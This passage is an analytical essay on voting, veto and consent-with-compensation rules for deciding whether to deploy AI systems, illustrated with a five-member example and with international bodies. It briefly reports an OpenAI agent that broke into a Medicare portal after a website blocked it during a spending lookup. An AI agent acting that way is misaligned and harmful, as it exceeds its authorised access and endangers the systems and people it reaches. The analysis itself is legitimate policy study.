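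Moulin also found that adding fixed votes from imaginary members, or "phantoms", can shift the result without encouraging false reports. With two phantoms at level 0, the seven votes are 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the median falls to 2. With four phantoms at level 0, the median is always the lowest level that any real member wants, here E's 0. Two phantoms have the same effect as requiring four of the five members to want at least a given level, and four phantoms have the same effect as requiring all five to want it. The phantoms help E only because it is cautious, and they would work against it if it needed a medical system that the others wanted to restrict.

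A single scale works reasonably well when plans differ only in how many people get access to a model, but not when location matters too. One plan might allow wide access but exclude E's region, while another allows narrow access starting with E, and the members may disagree about which is closer to no release. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) notes that a rule remains stable only if its Nakamura number is large enough for the number of dimensions. With five members, majority rule is reliably stable in only one dimension.

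Discussion might bring preferences closer to a single scale. Christian List and colleagues found results consistent with this in experiments where people gave their preferences before and after deliberating. But E's ranking in the three-plan example followed from where the first stage would take place, not from a misunderstanding that discussion could clear up.

### Comparing gains and losses

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule uses only rankings. Members could also report how much they would gain or lose under each plan, as they must when votes are proportional to stakes. The gains and losses below match the rankings in the three-plan example, and the option of no release counts as zero for everyone.

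| Member | Full | Staged | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +3 | 0 |
| B | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| D | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| E | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | +3 | 0 |

Staged release has the largest total, and there is no cycle because the plans are ranked by a single number. But if each unit of E's loss counts double, the totals become −3 for full release and −2 for staged release, so the best plan is not to release. Doubling E's numbers doesn't change E's ranking of the plans or the relative sizes of its losses. If the members have no common scale, they have no reason to prefer one set of totals to the other. Sen proved more generally that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's problem unless the measurements are comparable between people.

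Grades require less measurement. Each member could grade every plan as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or disastrous, and the group could choose the plan with the highest median grade. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a refined version of this method. It meets Arrow's conditions when restated for grades, because a plan's median grade doesn't depend on the grades of other plans.

Suppose A and B grade staged release good, C and D grade it excellent, and E grades it disastrous. The median grade is good, and it would still be good if E had graded the plan good, so E's objection has no effect. Members also need to mean the same thing by each grade. If A calls a lost contract "disastrous" and E reserves the word for the loss of its hospitals, the grades may be no more informative than rankings.

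### Voting on the requirements

Members could also decide what a system must achieve before anyone deploys it, instead of voting on finished plans. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for authorising an AI system for a particular use. Before development begins, everyone with an interest in the system, including the affected public, helps choose the measures used to judge it and the minimum results it must achieve. These requirements are binding, but the group may still have to decide whether the finished system has met them, since test results can be ambiguous.

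The proposal recommends multi-winner voting for choosing the measures and median-based methods for setting the numerical thresholds. In multi-winner voting, voters select several candidates at once, and sizeable groups can each get some of their choices. Median-based methods limit the influence of outliers and strategic votes.

This division would help E with the choice of tests but not with the pass mark. If the five members choose five tests by a proportional method, E, as a fifth of the group, can expect to choose one, perhaps a test of how often the system breaks into old hospital software. If they choose only three, E is too small a share of the group to be sure of choosing any. Suppose A would accept a success rate of up to 20% in E's test, B 15%, C 10%, D 5% and E 0%. The median is 10%. It would still be 10% if E, whose hospitals are at risk, were willing to accept 9%, because the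 median doesn't depend on how far below it E's limit is.

Choosing measures and thresholds together, with some guarantee of fairness, might solve this, but Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on how to do it. They also suggest that stakeholders whom a system affects more may deserve more weight, and that the group should decide the weights democratically. If the group sets them by majority vote, A, B, C and D can refuse to give E any extra weight. A proportional veto, which lets a subgroup exclude a share of the options that grows with the subgroup's size, would depend less on their goodwill.

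Agreeing on requirements early still has an advantage over voting on finished systems. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on a system has a strong reason to argue that a bad test result doesn't matter, but that's harder to argue if it agreed to the threshold before it knew the result. The later decision on whether the system has passed needs protection too, because four members who want to deploy could vote to accept an ambiguous result.

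Bachmann and colleagues want a separate authorisation for each use of a general-purpose system, since people may accept one use and reject another. Separate authorisation protects E only if the system stays within its authorised use. OpenAI's agent was looking up public medicine spending when it broke into the Medicare portal, and few councils would have refused to authorise the lookup. The requirements would have had to include a test of what the agent did when a website blocked it.

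## Blocking rights for minority groups

A rule can let a group of members stop a proposal that none of them could stop alone. Any threshold above a simple majority does this to some extent. If deployment needs four of five votes, any two members can block it. Some international organisations give minorities more blocking power than that, either by counting the votes of certain groups separately or by counting the same votes in two ways. A small group can then block a decision that nearly everyone else supports, but a single state that asks for too much can still be outvoted.

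### The chambers of the International Seabed Authority

The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has 36 members in four voting groups called chambers (Official Journal of the European Communities, *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI*, 1994).

| Chamber | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2% of the world's consumption or imports of the minerals |
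| Investors | 4 | States among the eight that have invested most in seabed mining |
| Exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same minerals from their own territory, including at least two developing states |
| Developing states | 6, plus the developing states among 18 regional members | States with special interests, such as island and landlocked states, and those elected by region |

The Council tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, a decision on substance needs two thirds of the votes cast, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. Three of the four exporters can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support. Without the chambers, opponents would need 13 votes to block a decision if all 36 members voted.

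The exporters come closest to being an exposed minority, because metal from the seabed could lower the price of the metal they sell. The agreement defines the investors by what they have spent and the consumers by what they buy. No chamber represents the states that environmental damage would hurt most. Island states share six seats with other interests and vote in the same chamber as the other developing states.

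According to the website UNCLOS Debate, the chambers protect minority interests while keeping one vote per state, and the idea goes back to a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration. The minority the United States had in mind presumably included rich states with mining companies.

The agreement reverses the rule for mining plans. If the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the votes, including a majority in every chamber, are against it. Two of the four investors can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members want to reject. If the Council doesn't act within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved automatically. The three exporters who could block an ordinary decision can block a mining plan only if the Commission doesn't recommend it, because the ordinary rule then applies. The Commission decides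 by simple majority, so a majority of its members determines which minority on the Council has the power to block.

### Counting the same votes in two ways

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Its Council also aims for consensus, but any member can demand a formal vote if consensus looks out of reach. According to GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), a decision then needs the support of 60% of the participating states, and those states must have provided 60% of all contributions. Both percentages refer to totals, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A Council member who represents several states may cast their votes separately, so a minority within that group can be counted apart from the majority.

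Suppose the five members used this rule and their contributions matched the earlier investment-based voting weights, from 40% for A down to 5% for E. If only E objected, deployment would pass with four of the five members and 95% of the contributions. E could block it with any two allies, or with A alone, since A and E together make 45% of the contributions. The rule gives rich and poor states some protection against each other, but E needs help from members who want to deploy in order to block deployment.

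The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a fund that helps developing countries stop using harmful chemicals. According to the treaty text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, decisions about the fund need two thirds of the votes cast if consensus fails. They also need a majority among the developing countries that qualify for special treatment because they use little of the chemicals, and a majority among all other parties. Half the votes in either group can therefore block a decision.

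An amendment to the Protocol made a similar change to another of its voting rules. According to UNEP, the old rule required the states in favour to account for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, and the amendment instead required majorities in the same two groups. The old rule had given blocking power to the largest users. Neither rule treats the most exposed states separately. The ozone hole forms over Antarctica, which puts Chile, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand at particular risk, but Chile and Argentina vote in one group and Australia and New Zealand in the other.

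The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states adopt laws, requires support from 55% to 72% of the states, representing 65% of the population, according to Forethought. The 55% threshold applies to proposals from the European Commission and means 15 of the 27 states. Under Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union, a blocking minority must also include at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy can't block a law on their own even though they have nearly half of the EU's population. The 13 smallest states, with only about a tenth of the population, can block a law because the other 14 are too few to pass it.

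| Body | Groups that can block | Basis of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority, ordinary decisions | Three members of a four-member chamber | Trade, investment and level of development |
| GEF | States with more than 40% of the participants or of the contributions | Number of states and money |
| Montreal Protocol's fund | Half the votes cast in either group | Level of development and use of the chemicals |
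| Council of the EU | 13 states, or four with more than 35% of the population | Number of states and population |

In the EU, any group of states can block a law if the group is large enough, so nobody has to decide in advance which states to protect. This is useful if different states are at risk each time. But four small states that face the same danger have too few people and too few votes to block a law together.

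### Ruling out a share of the options

All these rules determine whether a single proposal passes. When members have several plans to choose from, a group could instead have the right to rule out the plans it likes least. In 1981 Hervé Moulin proposed the *proportional veto*, which lets a group rule out a share of the options about equal to its share of the voters.

More exactly, suppose that n members choose among m plans. A group of s members that agree on which k plans are worst can rule them all out, whatever the others want, if

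k / m < s / n.

The group's share of the plans must be smaller than its share of the members, because otherwise nothing might be left. With five members and five plans, each member could rule out a different one. Moulin proved that no rule can give groups more than a proportional share without sometimes ruling out everything, as Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*

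The five members have equal shares of veto power, 0.2 each. Ruling out one of m plans requires slightly more than 1/m of the total. With six plans, that is about 0.17, so E can veto one alone. With only "deploy" and "do not deploy", a veto requires just over 0.5, so E cannot block deployment even with an ally, because together they have only 0.4.

E can therefore block its worst plan alone only if there are at least six plans. Two members who agree on the worst plan can block it only if there are at least three plans. With only two plans, a group needs more than half of the members to block either one.

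### Three reasons to block an option

Dong and colleagues build on Moulin's idea in a theory of collective consent. Each voter ranks the options and says which of them are acceptable. The result is a list of options that the group accepts, which may include all of them or none, and somebody else later chooses from the list. The paper gives three reasons to leave an option off it:

- Too few voters approve of it.
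- It comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- A clearly better option is available.

An option can stay on the list even if E refuses it, so this is not consent in the sense of a party itself agreeing to bear a risk.

The simplest way to exclude unpopular options is to require approval from a set share of voters, such as half. But this threshold doesn't account for who the opponents are or how low they rank the option. With a threshold of 50%, no minority can block an option on its own.

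For the protection of minorities, Dong and colleagues propose the *Disapproval Veto Core*, which contains every option that no group blocks. A group of s voters out of n blocks an option if two conditions hold:

1. The options that everyone in the group strictly prefers to it make up more than 1 − s/n of all options.
2. Nobody in the group approves of it.

Moulin's rule has only the first condition. It uses rankings alone, so a voter who finds every option acceptable can still block the one they like least, which the second condition prevents.

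Dong and colleagues prove that any rule with four properties must block at least every option that the Disapproval Veto Core blocks. First, a group whose views are the exact opposite of everyone else's must be able to block its worst options in proportion to its size. Second, a group's ability to block an option must depend only on its own members' views. Third, a group that can block an option must still be able to do so if one of its members comes to prefer more options to that one. Fourth, the group must also keep its block if a member starts to accept more of the other options.

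### When opponents count for more

The Disapproval Veto Core can accept an option that hardly anyone likes. Suppose five members are choosing among six plans. Each member ranks a different one of the first five plans last and rejects it, but approves of the other four. Everyone ranks the sixth plan second to last, and nobody approves of it. Each member blocks their last choice, so only the sixth plan survives.

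Giving everyone a larger veto budget would solve this. If the budgets double, an option needs the approval of at least half of the voters, but even the smallest minority can then block twice as many options as before. The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* increases the power of small groups much less. It replaces the group's share of all voters with the ratio of its size to the number of voters who approve of the option. A group of s voters blocks an option with a approvals if

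s / a > 1 − (share of the options that everyone in the group prefers to it),

and nobody in the group approves of it. An option without any approvals is always blocked. If the other n − s voters all approve, the group can block a share of about s / (n − s). The table shows what this means with 100 voters.

| Size of the group | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Doubled budgets |
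|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |

E gains a little from the change. If A, B, C and D approve of a plan, E's ratio is 1/4 instead of 1/5, so E can block the worst plan when there are five to choose from, instead of needing six. If D stops approving, the ratio rises to 1/3 and E needs only four plans, even if D likes some other plan less.

When there are only two plans, a group of just over a third can block deployment under the new rule if everyone else approves of it. E would need one ally instead of two. But suppose C joins E, while A, B and D reject the option of not deploying. Each side would then block the other's plan, so the group would accept neither. The result would depend on the status quo, as it does under unanimity.

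The Approval-Weighted Veto Core also avoids an odd effect of the original, in which a blocked plan can become acceptable by gaining an opponent. Suppose E blocks the worst of six plans, and a sixth member joins who also rejects that plan but ranks another one even lower. E is now one voter in six, so to keep the block it must prefer more than 5/6 of the plans to the blocked one. It prefers exactly 5/6, so the plan becomes acceptable. Under the approval-weighted version, four members still approve of the plan, so E's ratio is still 1/4 and the block stands.

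For the third reason, Dong and colleagues compare the options in pairs and keep those that can reach every other option through a chain of majority wins or ties. This also deals with cycles. If some options have everyone's approval, only those remain.

Applying this test after the Approval-Weighted Veto Core could help E more than the veto itself. Suppose the plans are full release, a restricted version that can't reach E's computers, and no release. A, B, C and D approve of full release and the restricted version, while E approves of the restricted version and no release. Only the restricted version has everyone's approval, so the test leaves only that plan, even though E can't block anything alone when there are only three plans. But if A falsely says it can't accept the restricted version, full release returns to the list. The paper assumes voters are truthful and leaves strategic voting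 for later work.

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five collections of votes. In CoVal, people ranked four AI responses to ethical prompts and flagged unacceptable ones. The political data come from nine surveys about real elections, and the synthetic elections each have 50 voters and five candidates. The kidney data contain rankings of 100 invented transplant patients, derived from the stated priorities of 301 people. In the Moral Machine data, the voters are 137 countries, and their votes on 100 random policies for self-driving cars are based on people's answers to dilemmas.

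| Dataset | Elections | Disapproval Veto Core accepts an option with less than 50% approval | 50% threshold accepts an option that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the political data, the least popular option that the Disapproval Veto Core accepted typically had the approval of only 4% of voters. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never made either error in the table because its definition rules them out, so the failure rates of the simpler rules are more informative. A majority threshold violated the proportional rights of a minority in 16% of the CoVal elections and 62% of the kidney elections.

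In 175 CoVal elections and all 60 Moral Machine elections, there was at least one option that everyone approved of. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core also accepted options that some people did not approve of in 132 of those CoVal elections and all 60 Moral Machine elections. Adding the comparison test removed these options, but it often left very few, usually about one in the kidney data.

These tests can't show whether the rules would protect an exposed minority. Dong and colleagues often had to construct the approvals, for example by assuming that a country accepts its top 20%, 30% or 40% of policies. Many voters in the political surveys ranked only their favourites, so the data show little about what they most wanted to avoid. More importantly, the people who ranked the kidney patients weren't waiting for a transplant themselves, and none of the datasets records how much each voter would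 lose.

### Near-identical plans

The number of plans on a list depends on how someone writes it. Suppose the members start with "deploy" and "do not deploy". E could propose waiting one, two, three or four months, so that the list has one version of deployment and five of waiting or not deploying. E prefers 5/6 of the plans to deployment, which is more than 4/5, so E can now block deployment under the Disapproval Veto Core. A can respond by adding a second version of deployment with a slightly different start date.

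| Versions of deployment | Versions of waiting or not deploying | Versions of deployment that E can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |

E needs four more versions of waiting for every version of deployment that A adds. In the third row, E can block one version of deployment only if it considers that version worse than the other. If it considers both equally bad, it strictly prefers only five of the seven plans to either, so it can't block anything.

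Dong and colleagues count each option on a finite list equally. The members could merge nearly identical plans, but someone would have to decide how similar plans must be to merge, and A and E would disagree.

Using a continuous range of plans avoids duplicates, but which plans can be blocked then depends on the scale. Suppose the members decide how many people may use a model, from one to a billion, and E wants as few as possible. E can rule out the top fifth of the range. That is anything above 800 million if the scale counts users, but anything above about 16 million if each step on the scale multiplies the number of users by ten. Dong and colleagues' mathematics works with either scale and doesn't determine which to use.

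Even if the six plans on the list really differ, E might block a staged release that starts on its own systems and still face a full release. E can on its own block every harmful plan only if those plans make up less than a fifth of the list.

### Numbers instead of losses

Both veto cores use only rankings and approvals, so a minority's blocking power depends on how many members agree, not on how much they stand to lose. E ranks deployment last and rejects it whether it expects to lose 6, 15 or 1,500, but when there are only two plans, it can't block deployment in any of these cases. A, B, C and D make up 80% of the members, so they can block not deploying, which leaves only the plan that harms E.

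The members could give E a larger veto budget to reflect its stake. With two plans, this gives the same results as votes in proportion to stakes, so E could block deployment only in the large-loss case. It also requires the same disputed measurements.

A chamber for exposed members would avoid exact measurements, since the members would only have to decide who belongs in it. In a small group, however, whoever makes that decision largely decides the vote. Suppose a majority of the exposed members can block a deployment. If E is the only exposed member, it has a veto and blocks deployment in both cases. If C and D also run some old software and count as exposed, they outvote E by two to one, because they still gain from deployment. If the chamber includes only members that would lose on balance, it will oppose every deployment.

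The Seabed Authority's rules offer a partial answer. The treaty sets the criteria for the first three chambers and lists the special interests. The Assembly of all members then lists the states that qualify for each group, and each group nominates its own representatives. The 2% test for consumers is easy to check against trade statistics, but "major net exporters" is more open to dispute. A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one. This rule might not protect E. A and B don't need a chamber of their own to pass deployments that most members already support, so they could give up their places among the developers and join the exposed chamber to outvote E.

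E would be safer if one third of the exposed chamber could block, or if new members needed the existing members' agreement to join. In a chamber of three, the lower threshold gives each member a veto, including any that joined for other reasons. Control over admission helps only the original members, and someone has to choose them.

Exposure to AI also changes faster than mineral exports. The Seabed Authority uses five years of trade statistics to identify consumers, whereas a model that can attack a common type of water pump could create a new exposed group as soon as a developer finishes training it. A list from the previous year would leave that group out. If the members draw up the list after they see the model, they will already know how each candidate for the chamber will vote. A better procedure would be for independent testers to try each model on widely used equipment. Every state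 that depends on equipment the model can break would then join the chamber. The members would have to agree to this procedure before they knew which states would benefit from it.

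## Consent and compensation

A chamber for exposed members can still outvote one of them. A consent rule requires each party that would bear a serious risk to agree individually, so any of them can refuse. For E, this works like a veto that it alone holds. But the rule also lets outsiders without a vote refuse, so it would have covered Services Australia and Hugging Face.

### Voting, consensus and silence

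When the members vote four to one for deployment, E takes part in the decision but doesn't agree to the risk. E joined knowing that the others might outvote it, and that can fairly count as agreement to a budget contribution. It's much less convincing as agreement to a 10% chance of ruin from a system that nobody had thought of when E joined.

Consensus requires only that nobody objects. Under the World Trade Organization's founding agreement, a decision passes by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so a state that can't afford to send someone counts as not objecting. A silence procedure doesn't need a meeting. Someone circulates a text, and it passes unless a member objects before a deadline. NATO uses this procedure, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in 2020 during the pandemic. If OpenAI's notice about the Medicare break-in, which Australian officials at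 first missed, had been a proposal under a silence procedure, Australia might have accepted it without anyone in the government reading it.

Members may also stay silent because objecting could hurt them, for example if they depend on A for loans or computer chips. And an objection has little effect if the group can vote afterwards, as the Seabed Authority's Council does. If a simple majority is then enough, A, B, C and D know they will win four to one, so they have no reason to offer E anything. The forerunner of the OSCE, a European security organisation, went further in 1992 by adopting "consensus minus one", which lets it act against a state without its agreement if that state has seriously violated its commitments. If a group used the same rule for AI deployment, it could proceed without the one member whose agreement matters most.

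### What makes consent valid

E has to know what it's agreeing to. A government can hire evaluators and ask its hospitals what software they run, and a company usually knows its own computers better than any outsider. But the developer knows most about the system, and a full account of how a model breaks into old software would help attackers. E's experts could instead test the model on a copy of E's computers and report only how often it got in. Most people the system might harm can't do any of this. Like the Bing users in India, they may not even know they are part of a test.

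E also needs a real option to refuse. In the small-loss case, if the system stays unused without E's agreement, E will want at least 6 to sign. If A can deploy anyway, E loses 6 whether it signs or not, so a payment of 1 is enough to get its signature. E has accepted the risk only if refusing would have kept the system off, so its signature alone doesn't prove acceptance. A large state can usually refuse, but a small state that rents its computing power from A may not be able to. A hospital may also be unable to refuse if every supplier of patient-record software has built the same AI agent into its product.

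A bigger problem is who has the authority to consent. Governments regularly accept risks on behalf of their citizens, for example when they license a chemical plant, and citizens who disagree can vote them out. But a doctor can't enrol a patient in a drug trial on the health minister's agreement alone. A minister's approval seems less adequate the closer a deployment comes to risking the deaths of identifiable people. A company has authority over its own property, so Hugging Face could have invited OpenAI to attack its servers, as companies often do with hired security testers. It couldn't have agreed on behalf of the developers who keep private models there, though.

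The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting the people concerned by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looking for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. If a finance minister approves a deployment in return for licence fees, the minister decides and benefits while patients in old hospitals bear the risk. The approval still has some value, but this division of roles is a reason to ask the hospitals too.

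E may learn of a danger after it has agreed, so it also needs a way to withdraw. Withdrawing consent only helps if somebody can still stop the system, and nobody can once a developer has published the model's weights.

### The argument for requiring consent

The argument that nobody may face a serious risk without agreeing to it has four premises:

1. People have a right that others don't seriously harm them without their agreement.
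2. This right also covers serious risks of such harm.
3. Only the person at risk, or someone with authority to speak for them, can give the agreement. Benefits to other people can't replace it.
4. The deployment would put people in E at serious risk.

If all four are true, the other members may not deploy without the agreement of those people.

Almost everyone accepts premise 1, with exceptions such as self-defence. For premise 2, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing it without checking whether anyone is below. The careless throw is less bad, but most people would call it wrong even if the brick landed on an empty pavement.

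Supporters of the larger total dispute premise 3. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) describes a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total health risk. The neighbours bear all of that risk and get a much smaller share of the benefits. Hansson finds it implausible to ignore this distribution, as standard risk analysis does. In the small-loss case, E is in the same position as the neighbours.

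But accepting premise 3 can mean accepting more expected deaths, as another of Hansson's examples shows. A chemical factory has a gas leak. The only person who can repair it would face a 90% chance of death, while letting the gas out would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Sending the repairman would therefore lead to 0.9 expected deaths, and letting the gas out would lead to 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could still decline to send him, to avoid treating him unfairly. Many people will agree that nobody may force him to go, but still be uneasy about roughly nine more expected deaths.

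Premise 4 depends on what counts as serious. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for a limit on lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. If E's ruin meant people's deaths, the 4% chance in the small-loss case would be 400 times 1 in 10,000, so neither running case is borderline. It is harder to decide which of the huge number of much smaller risks are serious.

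### Almost every act puts someone at risk

If everyone could refuse every risk, any resident could stop everyone else from driving in town, and a resident with bad lungs could stop the neighbours from heating with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". The same would happen with AI agents, because each agent that uses the live internet slightly raises the chance that something goes wrong on somebody's server. If every agent needed the consent of 10,000 organisations, and each organisation independently consented with a probability of 99.9%, only about one agent in 22,000 would get consent from all of them.

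Limiting the argument to serious risks would allow ordinary driving, but someone would have to decide where serious risks begin. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) considers a limit based on expected harm. He points out that the natural-rights tradition can't easily accept one, because it holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Since the tradition sets no minimum for harms that are certain to occur, it has no principled way to choose one for risks.

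Small risks also add up. Suppose a deployment needs E's consent only if its chance of ruining E is above 1%. A hundred independent deployments, each with a 0.9% chance of ruining E, would together have about a 60% chance of doing so, and none would need consent. A limit on the total risk to E from all deployments would prevent this, but the members would then have to decide which developers may use up the allowance.

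A very low limit is also hard to check. Showing with 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in 100,000 trials requires nearly 300,000 independent trials without an accident. A developer could run that many in a simulation, but E would have to trust that the simulation resembled its hospitals.

Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to keep such a right from causing paralysis. One is to set a threshold of risk, and the other is to let people override the right if they compensate those exposed. He argues that both face significant practical problems, and that the paralysis objection seems fatal to the right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. That may be too pessimistic about the uses of the right, because a 10% chance of ruin is clearly a serious risk even if nobody can say exactly where the threshold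 lies. A council could demand consent in such cases and leave small risks to ordinary rules, although people would constantly dispute the cases in between.

### Nozick on paying instead of asking

Nozick also asks why a society shouldn't let people violate others' rights whenever they pay for the damage. He defines full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than without the violation. Part of his answer is that violators who paid only this much would keep all the gains. In the small-loss case, full compensation is 6, so A, B, C and D would keep the entire surplus of 4. If they needed E's consent first, E could demand a share. Nozick calls the price that negotiations would have produced "market compensation" and says the best way to find it is to negotiate.

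He also thinks payment fails when people fear the harm in advance. Someone who hears that a neighbour received $2,000 for a broken arm might think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger says he may break their arm next month and will pay them the same sum if he does, they will spend the month afraid. A system that allowed this would frighten many people whose arms were never broken, and they would get no compensation for their fear. Hospital staff who know that an AI agent might shut down their wards, with payment to follow, are in much the same position.

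Yet Nozick doesn't want to forbid every act that lacks prior consent. Sometimes nobody knows in advance who the victim will be, or finding and asking all the possible victims would cost more than the act is worth. He would allow some such acts if the victims are compensated afterwards and the acts don't cause this kind of fear, though he admits he has no precise rule for which ones. He explicitly sets aside cases where the only obstacle is that the victim refuses.

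This makes Nozick's permission much narrower than "deploy and pay". E is a known party that takes part in the decision, and it refuses. Nothing in his argument lets the other four override that refusal by paying E. His argument does apply to unknown outsiders who face modest financial losses, such as one small firm among thousands whose website an agent might crash.

A society can forbid a risky act, or it can make the risk-taker compensate either those it harms or everyone it puts at risk. Consider 100 hospitals that each have a 4% chance of losing 150. Paying every hospital for the risk costs 6 each, or 600 in total, and paying only those that suffer a loss also costs 600 on average. Nozick notes that people who are paid for the risk can pool the money to compensate the victims. This works if the losses are independent, since about four hospitals will then need 150 each. If all 100 run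 the same software and one flaw affects them all, there is a 96% chance of no claims and a 4% chance of claims worth 15,000 against a fund of 600. Such a shared failure is more realistic for AI, because a model that can attack one hospital can usually attack others like it.

The same problem affects E alone. In the small-loss case, the winners gain 10 from deployment, but E's loss, if it occurs, is 150. The winners' promise to pay afterwards is credible only if they have enough other wealth, have deposited the money, or have bought insurance.

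Nozick also thinks people can owe compensation in the opposite direction. If a society stops someone from doing something common and important, such as driving, because it is unusually dangerous when they do it, the people made safer should compensate them for the disadvantage. But he thinks people living near a factory surely owe its owner nothing for preventing a dangerous manufacturing process. Releasing a powerful new model seems more like running the factory than driving to work, so E wouldn't owe A anything for refusing.

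### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but he allows other considerations to override it. He then tries five rules in turn for deciding when they do. The table applies them to the small-loss numbers, first with E exposed in every deployment and then with each of the five members exposed in one of five deployments.

| A risk is acceptable only if | E exposed every time | Members take turns |
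|---|---|---|
| Someone's benefit outweighs it | Allowed | Allowed |
| The exposed person's own benefit outweighs it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| As above, or several people share the same risk and each gains overall | Forbidden | Allowed |
| It belongs to a social system of risks that works to the exposed person's advantage | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The same, and the system is fair | Forbidden | Allowed |

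If the members take turns in all five positions, each ends up with 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 − 6 = 4. If E is exposed all five times, it loses 30. With the large-loss numbers, each member loses 5 by taking turns, and all five rules forbid deployment.

Hansson rejects the first rule because it lets one person's gain justify another's exposure, and the second because it would stop nearly all traffic and industry. The third allows people to exchange the risks that their car journeys impose on each other. The fourth also lets someone who lives near one factory accept its fumes because they use the products of another. Hansson prefers the last rule, which he calls a preliminary proposal. It adds fairness because the fourth would allow a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

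Hansson's rule is a good answer to the objection about driving, and it doesn't require thousands of signatures. It also covers a persistent minority. If every new model puts E's old computers at risk, the system is acceptable only if E gets enough in return, perhaps cheap access to medical AI or money to replace the computers. But someone must judge whether E's share is fair, and if the members vote on that, A, B, C and D decide what they owe E. The rule also gives a state no right to refuse the exchange, however generous it is.

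Another way to avoid asking everyone is to ask what they would agree to if they didn't know their own position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this doesn't settle much. John Harsanyi assumed people would consider every position equally likely to be theirs and choose the option with the highest average. In the running example, deployment averages +0.8 in the small-loss case and −1 in the large-loss case, so they would deploy only in the small-loss case. John Rawls thought they would choose the option that makes the worst position as good as possible. Without compensation, the worst result from deployment is −6 in the small-loss case and −15 in the large-loss case, so they would deploy in neither. E hasn't actually agreed to either way of choosing.

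### How much the winners would have to pay

If E really can refuse, the other members have to make it an offer. The table shows what each side ends up with.

| Payment to E | Small-loss case: E | Small-loss case: others | Large-loss case: E | Large-loss case: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | +10 | −15 | +10 |
| 6 | 0 | +4 | −9 | +4 |
| 8 | +2 | +2 | −7 | +2 |
| 10 | +4 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 15 | +9 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

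In the small-loss case, any payment to E from 6 to 10 leaves nobody worse off, provided that the winners divide it sensibly, for example in proportion to their gains. With a payment of 6, A would pay 2.4, B 1.8, C 1.2 and D 0.6. A payment of 6.8 could leave all five with 0.8 each, which would satisfy both Rawls's rule and Harsanyi's. In the large-loss case, E needs at least 15 and the others have only 10 to give, so no payment works and the system stays unused.

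Consent with compensation thus selects the option with the higher total in both cases, and E doesn't end up worse off in either. Voting in proportion to stakes also stops the large-loss deployment, but it leaves E with −6 in the small-loss case. Consent with compensation also doesn't require anyone to measure E's loss on a common scale, because E decides whether the money is enough. However, a poor state may accept a low price because it's poor.

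Bargaining is the weak point. E can hold out for nearly 10, since the others prefer a tiny gain to none. That changes who gets the surplus but doesn't prevent the deployment. Holding out does more damage when several parties can refuse. Suppose E's loss of 6 falls on three hospitals, 2 each, and each has to consent. If each demands its own loss plus the whole surplus of 4, the deal fails because their demands total 18 and the others gain only 10.

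Uncertainty about E's loss can also prevent a worthwhile deal. If the others think E is equally likely to lose 6 or 9, an offer of 9 always succeeds and leaves them with 1. An offer of 6 leaves them with 4 if E accepts, which happens half the time, so they gain 2 on average. They will therefore offer 6, and half the time E will refuse a deployment that would have increased the total.

The winners may also try to avoid paying. B, C and D together gain 6, exactly enough to compensate E, so A can argue that the others don't need its money. D can make the same argument with much more justification. A fixed rule for sharing the cost would help, as long as the members agree on it before anyone knows who will gain from which system.

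Sometimes it's cheaper to reduce the harm than to pay for it. Nozick suggests that airlines or airports might soundproof houses near an airport and then pay for any remaining loss in their value. Suppose replacing E's old software costs 3 and cuts E's chance of losing 150 from 10% to 2%, leaving an expected loss of 3. The winners can then pay for the new software, cover that expected loss and still have 4 left, although no cash payment could have made the original large-loss deployment acceptable to E.

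### Compensation that nobody pays

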